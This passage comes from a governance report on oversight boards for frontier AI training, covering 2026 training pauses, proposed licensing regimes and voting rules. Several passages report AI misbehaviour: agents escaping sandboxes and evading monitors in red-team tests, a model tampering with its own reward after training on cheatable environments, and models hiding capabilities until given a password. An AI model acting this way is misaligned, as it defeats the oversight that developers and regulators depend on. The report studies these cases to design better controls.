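| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Attack tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
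| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next model | Management's satisfaction with security and alignment |

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that many Astra jobs were still waiting for stricter security by 18 August, when OpenAI described all this publicly, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the incident probably cost $4–15 million. OpenAI wrote of "great cost", presumably mostly from engineering work and lost time.

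OpenAI also gave its staff a standing power to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is the right default when they are uncertain. However, OpenAI's target for issuing the alert is also 30 minutes, so a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detected the possible breach. No review board could act that quickly, so boards should leave emergency stops to staff and decide when work may restart.

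OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*. Ten days earlier, it had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it did not publish how much would be enough. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the run met a standard or management decided it had waited long enough.

The September pause is better documented in public. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before restarting reinforcement learning, 11 days after stopping it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*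 quotes a company statement saying that agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors. The tests were thorough, but OpenAI designed them, judged the results and made the repairs itself.

On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

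A review board can learn more from Anthropic's April freeze, though it was less dramatic. By spring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

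Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, to find out how much this mattered. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Two runs of the same size can therefore carry different risks, depending on the tasks in them. A board that approves only an amount of compute would miss this difference, and so would one that reviews a run only once, before it starts, because developers keep adding environments.

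In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a similar problem at companies that use AI rather than train it. A system can keep its approval after an update or a new use changes what it does, so she wants boards to treat such changes as reasons to reopen the approval. A board that reviews training could do the same when the mix of environments changes substantially.

In some cases, Anthropic's human reviewers also dismissed the automatic system's warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Any board should expect this kind of failure. Anthropic has since begun tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

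Anthropic told Axios that it paused some AI training over the summer because it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review and others needed a newer detector. Resuming in stages seems sensible because safer training can restart while riskier environments are still being checked.

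The most recent pause is also the hardest to check. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

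techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day training begins. Its author also notes that the October filing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", as a risk to investors. That earlier disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, and the author accepts that the company probably did postpone something. But neither the filing nor the essay lets an outsider check how long the delay was or whether the new standard was met.

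Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The rule limits how the company uses its compute, not how much it has, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capability.

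OpenAI and Anthropic name no director, board committee or trustee in their August accounts of the pauses. Anthropic credits its security team with starting a company-wide security effort in April, which reassigned about 150 product engineers and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Otherwise both companies write only of what "we" did. OpenAI's full board could have ordered its three pauses, either under company law or by reversing a decision under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's board could have done the same, and the trust could have acted only through the board. Nobody outside the companies could have stopped the training by withdrawing a licence.

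The pauses therefore show that managers will stop training when they are worried, even when stopping has drawbacks, but they are not evidence that a board can make reluctant managers stop. Neither company reported in August that it had cancelled or postponed a hardware order.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

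- Technical controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

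The board committee's tasks do not include approving training runs, hardware purchases or the division of compute among teams. No compute threshold or other trigger requires a planned project to go to the committee before it starts. A determined committee could argue that it cannot ensure repairs unless it can delay a run until they are finished, but management could dispute that interpretation. Nvidia's signature adds little here because the four layers concern the companies' own models, not chip sales.

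The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no common auditor or shared testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard. For OpenAI, which has had a board safety committee since 2024, the outside auditor is probably the larger change, because the committee would receive evidence that did not come from the managers it oversees.

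Embedded evaluators, independent experts with the kind of access that employees have, would go further. In September Amodei proposed that companies bring in such evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November.

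For a recent review, Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would have been hard to measure without that access. An evaluator with the same access could also confirm when a delayed training run began, or whether anyone had used a new model during the 14-day wait. This would answer much of the complaint on techtrenches.dev.

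Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators can inspect and report but cannot stop a training run. He would leave that to legislation, and in his November essay he asks for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

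## Public boards that would approve training: the detailed proposals

A law like the one Amodei wants needs a public body to apply it. Writers on AI risk proposed such bodies long before anyone measured AI projects in FLOP.

### From research ethics to licensing

In 2004 Richard Posner, a US federal judge, proposed a federal board that would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox later applied the idea to AI, modelling their boards on the institutional review boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. The boards would look for work that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They could respond with supervision, limits on funding, or a partial or complete ban. Grant Wilson, a lawyer,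 preferred a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

The early version of the AI review board could therefore restrict a project's funding. Neither of the two detailed designs below gives its board that power.

Critics replied that nobody could draw a clear line between AGI research and ordinary AI research, so a board would not know which projects to review. A compute threshold avoids this problem, though it has the faults described earlier. Others thought that AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that developers could easily build it in secret. That looks much less likely now that frontier training needs such large sites. The objection that remains most convincing is that a board that holds back careful researchers may only help someone else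 build AGI first.

In 2023 the idea reached the US Senate as a call for licences. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators in April that "we need a licensing regime". OpenAI's Sam Altman said after a hearing in May that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would let a regulator audit applicants and make licences depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

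These statements mostly concern what a company must do before it deploys a model. They leave open whether the agency would also approve the training, and on what evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that quotes all three, tries to specify the procedure.

### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new type of aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a list of requirements, the manufacturer tests prototypes against them, and the FAA checks the results before anyone may sell the plane. In the proposal, a hypothetical agency in the Department of Energy would do the same job for AI. The paper copies aviation mainly because of its safety record. US commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the time the paper was written, with more than ten million flights a year.

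Suppose the company with 100,000 chips wants to do its 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run under this system. It starts talking to the agency informally soon after releasing its previous model. Once it has a rough plan, it reports how many operations it expects to use in pre-training and fine-tuning combined. Projects at or below 10²⁶ FLOP normally leave the process at this point, though the agency may keep one that is just under the threshold or has an unusual design. This project remains in the process because it would use three times the threshold.

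The agency then decides whether the project needs a certification board, and almost any project of this size would need one. The board consists of independent machine-learning experts, the senior officials assigned to the project and any consultants it asks for. It chooses how closely to follow the project based on the company's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the company wants to release the model.

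To start training, the company must submit a Training Authorization Application with five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and where the company plans to deploy it
- a timetable that gives the number of operations for each stage, including reinforcement learning
- forecasts of how well the model will perform at several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with a margin of error for each
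- the safety measures that will apply during training, which must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
- the security of every data centre that will hold the model, and of the code and staff accounts that can reach it

The company has a reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating the model's capabilities means paying for safeguards it does not need, while underestimating them risks a pause in the middle of the run. The board can demand whatever information it needs to check the application. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues an authorisation that names the model, the compute for each stage and the data centres.

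During training, the company tests each checkpoint and compares the results with its forecasts. If a result falls outside the margin, the company must revise its later forecasts, and if it now expects a much more capable model, it must raise its safety and security to match. The board can also force a pause. The report gives the example of a model that equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve a lot. This company would be a third of the way through on day 30, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

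During training, the agency and the company write two more documents. One lists the requirements for release, and the other sets out the tests that will show whether the model meets each of them. Aviation requirements can be very exact, such as the rule that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual aircraft, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. An AI agency could do the same if a model developed an unexpected ability during training. *Certified Safe* recommends making the requirements as specific as possible, but acknowledges that early versions may have to rely more on broad principles.

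Writing these documents during training saves time only if training takes months, as the report assumes. The company's 90-day run would leave enough time. Meta's Prometheus site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days, so a run there just over the threshold would end before the two sides had agreed on much.

The design also requires no approval between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which it treats as a single phase. Anthropic's trouble with unvetted training environments in the spring of 2026 suggests this is a mistake. An application written before pre-training could not have described environments that did not exist yet. Inspectors might notice the change, but the company would not have to stop and seek approval for it.

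After training, the company carries out the tests and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency has full access to the model, so it can repeat a sample of the tests without telling the company which ones, and add tests of its own. If the model falls short, the board can ask for more evidence. The company can instead change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or apply to deploy it more narrowly. Any deployment that the final certificate does not permit is illegal, even inside the company. After release, the agency continues to inspect and collect incident reports, and it can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

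### The author's list of challenges

*Certified Safe* lists thirteen challenges and grades twelve of them by "depth". A shallow challenge is not a major barrier, a deep one needs much more work before the system could succeed, and a blurry one could prove to be either.

| Grade | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Deep | Secret deployment, or swapping one model for another; writing a complete list of requirements; proving that a model meets them; erosion of the compute threshold; delays that cost the US its lead |
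| Blurry | Faked test results; neglect of required safety and security measures; measuring how large and how likely the risks are; hiring enough experts |
| Shallow | Training without permission; regulating a large number of firms; burdens on small or new firms |
| Not graded | Whether a different kind of regulation would work better |

The first deep challenge is that a company could copy a newly trained model and have its own engineers use it without waiting for a certificate. It could also certify one model and deploy another. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password. The report compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned the truth when an employee defied his supervisors and told them, so the report recommends protecting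 whistleblowers.

Companies have a reason to behave well, because each frontier model is out of date within a year or so and a company that has lost the regulator's trust may wait longer for its next approval. This incentive is weaker when the stakes of a single model are very high. If managers believed that one model would put them permanently ahead, they would care much less about the next application.

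Writing the requirements is hard because regulators lack an accident record for AI like the one aviation has built up over decades. They may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen, and separate dangers may combine in ways that no list covers. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a space launch to 0.0001, but nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a new AI model.

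The "shallow" grade for training without permission now looks too optimistic. It rested partly on the duty to report large clusters under Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. It also rested on the huge cost of frontier training, which is now a stronger reason than it was. But individual training runs are still hard to see from outside, so "blurry" would be a fairer grade.

The author also suggests that the government might begin by approving only releases, and add approval of training later, once models become more attractive to thieves. In this design, theft is the main reason for controlling training, because a spy can steal a finished model before its release. The incidents of 2026 are a second reason, because they happened before there was any release to block.

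### A board inside a single government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes instead that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, and asks how to make that project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should do this or is likely to. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

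The project would have a civilian board of technical experts, somewhat like the commission that regulates US nuclear power. An act of Congress would give the board binding power over whether to train a large model at a new level of compute and whether to use a trained model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site.

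Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the new level of compute in FLOP. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities, and whenever effective compute grew by a set multiple. When she wrote, OpenAI's own policy set that multiple at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six.

She proposes four checkpoints in the life of a single model:

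1. before pre-training, once the plans for the run are final
2. after pre-training, before fine-tuning and the other work that follows it
3. before the project uses the model internally, when the board could allow some uses and refuse others
4. before the model receives access to more systems, data or computing resources

At each checkpoint the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board must agree before the project can continue. If the team cannot make its case, the project waits, even if that is only because nobody yet knows how to make one. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this may well happen with very advanced models, so she expects pauses and accepts that her rules would delay AGI until the science improved.

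She suggests a simple majority for decisions that carry less risk and are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test or changing what teams must report. Decisions with larger or permanent consequences, including using a new model internally and restarting training after a pause, would need a supermajority. She does not say how large it should be, but any supermajority rule would let a minority of members keep a run from starting or resuming.

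Stopping a run would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have the run halted through one designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. A saboteur could misuse the staff's power to halt runs, but only briefly, because any pause of more than about an hour would need senior approval.

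The board would rule on technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others. It could decide that a model was too dangerous to train any further, but not whether to open talks with China as a result. This limit is meant to keep a handful of people from gaining too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy cannot be cleanly separated. Members who fear a rival may accept more risk without noticing it. If the project wanted to use a model for intelligence forecasts, the board could check how often the model made things up, but the decision would also depend on how other governments might react.

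The board would also approve a plan for using AI to do AI research, including limits on what the systems may decide and how much they may speed up the work. If the systems made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period addresses the same danger, but it is a self-imposed rule that Anthropic can drop.

### What each board could refuse

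The two boards have similar powers over a training run. They differ more in what happens before and after it, and neither controls the purchase of hardware.

| Decision | *Certified Safe* | Hastings-Woodhouse | A board with budget authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips or leasing a data centre | No | No | Yes |
| Dividing chips among teams | No | No | Yes, if its remit goes that far |
| Training at an insecure site | Yes | Yes, through the safety case | Only before the purchase |
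| Starting a large run | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, at a new level of compute | Only by withholding chips |
| Moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning | No separate gate | Yes | Only by withholding chips |
| Using a model internally | Yes, as a form of deployment | Yes | Only by withholding chips |
| Releasing a model to the public | Yes | Can halt deployment, but has no separate checkpoint | Only by withholding chips |
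| Giving a model in use more compute | No | Yes | Yes, if it needs new chips |

Two of the boards' powers come close to controlling hardware. Under *Certified Safe*, the board can refuse to let a company train at a data centre with poor security. A company that expected this would build a more secure site, or buy space in one, so the rule would influence its purchases even though the board wouldn't review them. Hastings-Woodhouse's fourth checkpoint covers computing resources directly, but only those the model itself can use. It would apply if staff wanted to give an AI agent a thousand more chips for its experiments, but not if the project ordered a hundred thousand more chips for its next training run.

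The gap matters most after a refusal. If the certification board turned down the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could spend the same ninety days on ten runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each well under the threshold. None would produce the model the company had wanted, but it might learn from them how to build that model with less compute. In the government project, leaders could also move idle chips to smaller experiments, although the board might learn of these through the reporting rules.

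### Proposals that reach the money

Of the proposals discussed so far, the compute reserve described by Sastry and colleagues comes closest to budget authority, because it would decide every six months how many chips to release to buyers. Other approaches would use powers that governments and funders already have.

The most direct is public spending. If the US government ran Hastings-Woodhouse's project, Congress would have to vote the money for its chips and could refuse. Congress could also hold back part of that money until her board had approved the project's plans, though she does not link the funding to the board herself. The board could then block part of the budget without having to manage it. US spending laws already withhold money from some programmes until officials deliver a report or a certificate. This would not affect a company that pays for its own chips.

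Conditions on federal funding have the same weakness. They could make a university or a defence contractor accept review of its computing plans, but a company that doesn't want the money can ignore them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* counts such conditions among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI, together with export controls and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It adds that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

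The Defense Production Act might apply to private companies too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities that are essential to national defence. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether that would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The president would hold budget authority on an enormous scale, and the safety board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have no part in it.

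A private funder could also decide which projects continue. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested an organisation that would fund research on safe AGI like a venture capital firm, backing promising teams and dropping those that made too little progress. This needs no new law, since teams accept the terms when they take the money. But Legg suggested it when a wealthy donor could still have paid for a leading project. And a safety board might need to cut off a team because its progress was too fast, rather than too slow.

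These proposals are much less complete than the two designs for approving runs. The reserve at least has a timetable and an example of a decision. The others are only powers that someone could use, with no application procedure, standard of evidence or grounds for refusal.

### What budget authority would add and lose

A board that reviewed purchases could refuse a company years earlier, before it had a cluster and a team waiting to use it. Its decision would also be simpler. A board that approves runs has to decide what counts as a single run, whether the company's forecasts are believable and whether a surprising test result is serious. The size of an order, such as 100,000 chips, is written in the contract. It is also easier to confirm that chips were never delivered than that they were never used for a particular job.

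But a limit on hardware mainly slows training. If the board allowed the company only 50,000 chips, the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 180 days instead of 90. That gives more time for testing and oversight, but the company ends up with the same model. To prevent the run by limiting chips alone, the board would have to allow so few that training became impractically slow, and that would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

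The larger loss is information, as the five parts of the application under *Certified Safe* show. Suppose the company applied in 2027 for a cluster due to open in 2029. It could not yet describe the model or its training data, and could only guess at the training timetable. It could forecast average performance by extrapolating from earlier models, but not particular dangerous abilities, and without forecasts of those abilities it could only outline its safety measures. It could answer fully only on the security of the site, which is also the part that most needs an early answer, because walls, power supplies and internal networks are much cheaper to change before the site is built.

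Even if the company told the board what the cluster was for, its plans could change in two years, and the chips that serve customers can often train models as well. If managers used a cluster approved for serving customers to train a model instead, a board that reviewed only purchases would not review the change. So budget authority could replace approval of training runs only if the board was willing to refuse large clusters whatever their purpose. Otherwise, the board or a second body also needs to approve the runs.

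Budget authority would also be hard to fit within the limits that Hastings-Woodhouse sets. If two projects were equally safe and there were chips for only one, a board that divided the chips would have to choose on other grounds, such as profit or military value, and those are the strategic decisions she wants to keep away from it. Most of this could be avoided by giving the board only the power to refuse or postpone requests for hardware on safety grounds. Managers, or Congress in a public project, would then divide whatever the board allowed.

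## Choosing members, voting rules and deadlines

The closest existing models for a board that can refuse compute on safety grounds are the committees that allocate time on public supercomputers and nuclear safety bodies. The committees already grant and refuse compute, and the nuclear bodies have decades of experience in judging danger.

### How a supercomputer committee handles an application

The US Department of Energy owns two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. Its INCITE programme allocates 60% of the time on them. A second programme allocates 30% to research close to the department's mission, and the laboratory directors hand out the last 10% at their discretion, according to INCITE (2024).

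Researchers who wanted INCITE computing time in 2027 had to apply between early April and mid-June 2026. The programme expected most awards to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. A node is one of the roughly ten thousand servers in each machine. Panels of outside scientists, one for each discipline, judge the scientific merit, method, team and size of the request. Staff at the computing centres separately check whether the team's software is ready to use the machine well. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then chooses the winners, mainly by potential impact. Awards can last up to three years, but the programme reviews them annually.

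For 2026, the INCITE programme received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and announced 75 awards, a success rate of 52% (INCITE, 2025). For 2024, HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reported the same number of awards from 108 proposals, so the success rate was higher, at 69%.

The committee judges merit first and readiness second. Its published criteria don't include danger, and nobody has to estimate what harm the results could do. Applicants must declare proprietary or export-controlled data and software, but only so that the centre can protect this material.

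For most awards this seems reasonable. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a million node-hours on Frontier provide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Biology is a harder case because specialised models need much less compute. One 2026 award gave a team 640,000 node-hours to design new proteins from instructions in ordinary language. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this project is dangerous, but reviewers using the published criteria would not single out a dangerous project.

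Europe's EuroHPC programme, the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource also share public machines among researchers. In 2023 the task force that planned the American resource asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years and endorsed an ethics advisory board. Russell Wald of Stanford University, whose institute had proposed the board, says in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) that researchers get the computing power they need and adopt good practices in return. A safety board with budget authority could offer the same exchange to researchers who depend on public machines.

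### Binding decisions and advice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five seats and licenses civilian reactors, which cannot legally run without a licence. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also has five seats, but it can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy about the safety of nuclear weapons sites. The energy secretary must respond to a formal recommendation but may reject it.

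The board that advises the US Department of Energy on safety at defense nuclear sites has struggled to keep its seats filled. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found only two members in August 2025, one with a term about to expire. Congress had barred members from staying past their terms in most cases. GAO warned that with one member the board would lose its power to issue recommendations and hold hearings. Board officials also feared that the department would pay less attention to their letters.

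The second member left in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Before leaving, he delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to demand reports from the department. The remaining member, Lee, is the only signatory of the letter *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026), in which she "advises" the department to keep enough safety staff at work during any future government shutdown.

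Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, found in 2023 that Meta's Oversight Board was the only company ethics board whose decisions were binding, and only on content on Facebook and Instagram. They doubt that a company can legally bind itself to a board of its own employees, which management could also disband. A company can agree by contract to follow a separate organisation's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. For a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, the penalty would have to be very large to deter a breach.

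Lenders and landlords could help a board that reviews hardware purchases by refusing to sign loans or leases until they have seen the board's consent. No outside party has a similar opportunity when a team starts a training run on chips the company already owns.

### Appointment and removal

Poor appointments can end a board before it starts work. Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI in 2019 and closed it a week later, after employees petitioned against two members. Axon, which makes Tasers, let its directors choose the first members of its ethics board, while Meta set up a special committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues generally prefer a special committee, because it has more time and expertise. They add that a board is more independent if it chooses its own members after that.

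If a board's members choose new members themselves, they may pick people who think as they do and make the same mistakes. Dividing the appointments among several bodies would reduce this risk. For a company's review board, these might be the directors, the safety staff and an outside scientific academy.

Schuett and colleagues would allow a member's removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Members should never lose their seats because of how they voted. A company can write this protection into a contract, but a US public board probably can no longer have it.

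On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) extends the ruling to other independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious, because the Court ruled only on the trade commission and upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day. But the Court treated carrying out an act of Congress against private parties as executive power, which the president must control, and a board that licensed training runs would be exercising that power.

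The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. On most commissions the president's party holds a bare majority of the seats, so requiring four votes on a five-seat board would require at least one vote from the other side. The rule has to count all five seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise a president could dismiss two opponents and leave three allies able to approve anything. Even a well-written rule protects only against reckless approvals, because a president who wanted to stop every project could dismiss enough members to make approval impossible.

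### Expertise, conflicts of interest and staff

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. The technical expertise needed depends on what the board reviews. To judge a training run, members need to understand capability tests and the security of model weights. To judge a request for hardware, they need to know about data-centre construction and contracts, and be able to estimate what the capacity could train in two years' time.

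A board can also get its expertise from advisers. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to have an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reports directly to the commissioners. A similar arrangement would suit AI because many of the people who know most about frontier training have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. They could declare their interests and advise the board without having a vote.

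NIH, the main US funder of medical research, defines a conflict of interest as any financial interest, relationship or other circumstance that could affect a reviewer's impartiality or make a reasonable person doubt it. Reviewers must disclose possible conflicts before they take part. Members of an AI board should disclose shares, past employers, research grants and free access to a company's models.

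Members with a conflict of interest should withdraw from the case, but this can leave a small board short of votes. If a five-member board requires a supermajority of four and two members withdraw, the project fails whatever its merits. A board with such a rule needs alternates who can step in.

Members also need paid time for the work. Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year, and its members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or about $15,000 in total. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time, reportedly for six-figure pay. Meta gives that board about $20 million a year through a trust, and funds the trust several years ahead to reduce the company's leverage over individual decisions. A board reviewing frontier training would need something closer to Meta's arrangement because each application would contain a lot of technical evidence.

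A board's staff are at least as important as its members. Nuclear commissioners usually vote on papers written by the agency's staff, so they do not have to rely on the applicant's account. The commissioners must also approve the appointment and removal of certain senior officials, which makes it harder for the chairman to replace an official whose advice is unwelcome.

A company board has no such staff unless the company pays for them. Schuett and colleagues warn that management may withhold information, send it late or bury it in long documents. They advise boards to compare several sources, and they expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. For a board with budget authority, the most useful records are draft contracts and the logs of which teams use which chips.

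### The voting rule

Suppose a board has five members. Each judges a project correctly 80% of the time, whether it is safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of them vote for an unsafe project is

C(5, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from five. An unsafe project passes a simple majority if three, four or five members are wrong. The chances are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, which add up to 5.8%.

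| Votes needed | Unsafe projects that pass | Safe projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One member deciding alone | 20% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

A simple majority approves fewer unsafe projects than a single judge and refuses fewer safe ones. Requiring four votes cuts unsafe approvals by a further factor of almost nine, but the board then refuses about a quarter of safe projects.

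Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe projects are and how much harm they do. If 10 projects in 100 are unsafe, requiring four votes instead of three stops, on average, about 0.5 more unsafe projects and refuses about 18 more safe ones. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if approving an unsafe project is at least 36 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That condition is easy to meet for a model that could help to cause mass deaths, but probably not for an ordinary order of chips to serve customers. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to keep supermajorities for decisions with large or permanent consequences fits this reasoning.

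Absences can change these results. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Voting* (2016), a chapter of its internal procedures, commissioners who do not respond do not count towards the majority. An earlier edition set the quorum at three. If only three members of the imaginary board vote, two can approve a project, and the share of unsafe projects that pass rises from 5.8% to 10.4%. Requiring three votes in favour, however many members attend, cuts that share to 0.8%, but then only 51% of safe projects pass. To get the results in the table, the board needs all five members to vote.

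### Shared information and shared incentives

The calculation also assumes that each member's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. This is unlikely on a real board, where everyone reads the same application and test results. If the company's tests missed a dangerous ability, all five members will probably miss it too.

Suppose that in half of all cases the members follow the same report, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently as before. With a simple majority, 13% of unsafe projects now pass instead of 5.8%. If approval requires four votes out of five, 10% pass instead of 0.7%. The stricter rule still refuses many more safe projects (23% against 13%), but it now lets through only slightly fewer unsafe ones. If members always followed the same report, the voting rule would make no difference, and five people would do no better than one.

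Paying for a second, independent set of tests may achieve more than a stricter voting rule. Members could also split the work, with one reading the raw test logs and another interviewing the engineers.

Members may lean towards approval if they hope to work in the industry or fear that a rival country will get ahead. Suppose each of five members judges independently and approves 95% of safe projects but also 40% of unsafe ones. Under a simple majority rule, the board would approve 32% of unsafe projects. If approval required four votes, the board would approve only 9% of unsafe projects and still approve 98% of safe ones, so a supermajority is a good remedy for this bias. A supermajority would help less if the pressure rose and fell for all members together, for instance after news of a rival's breakthrough, because their errors would then coincide.

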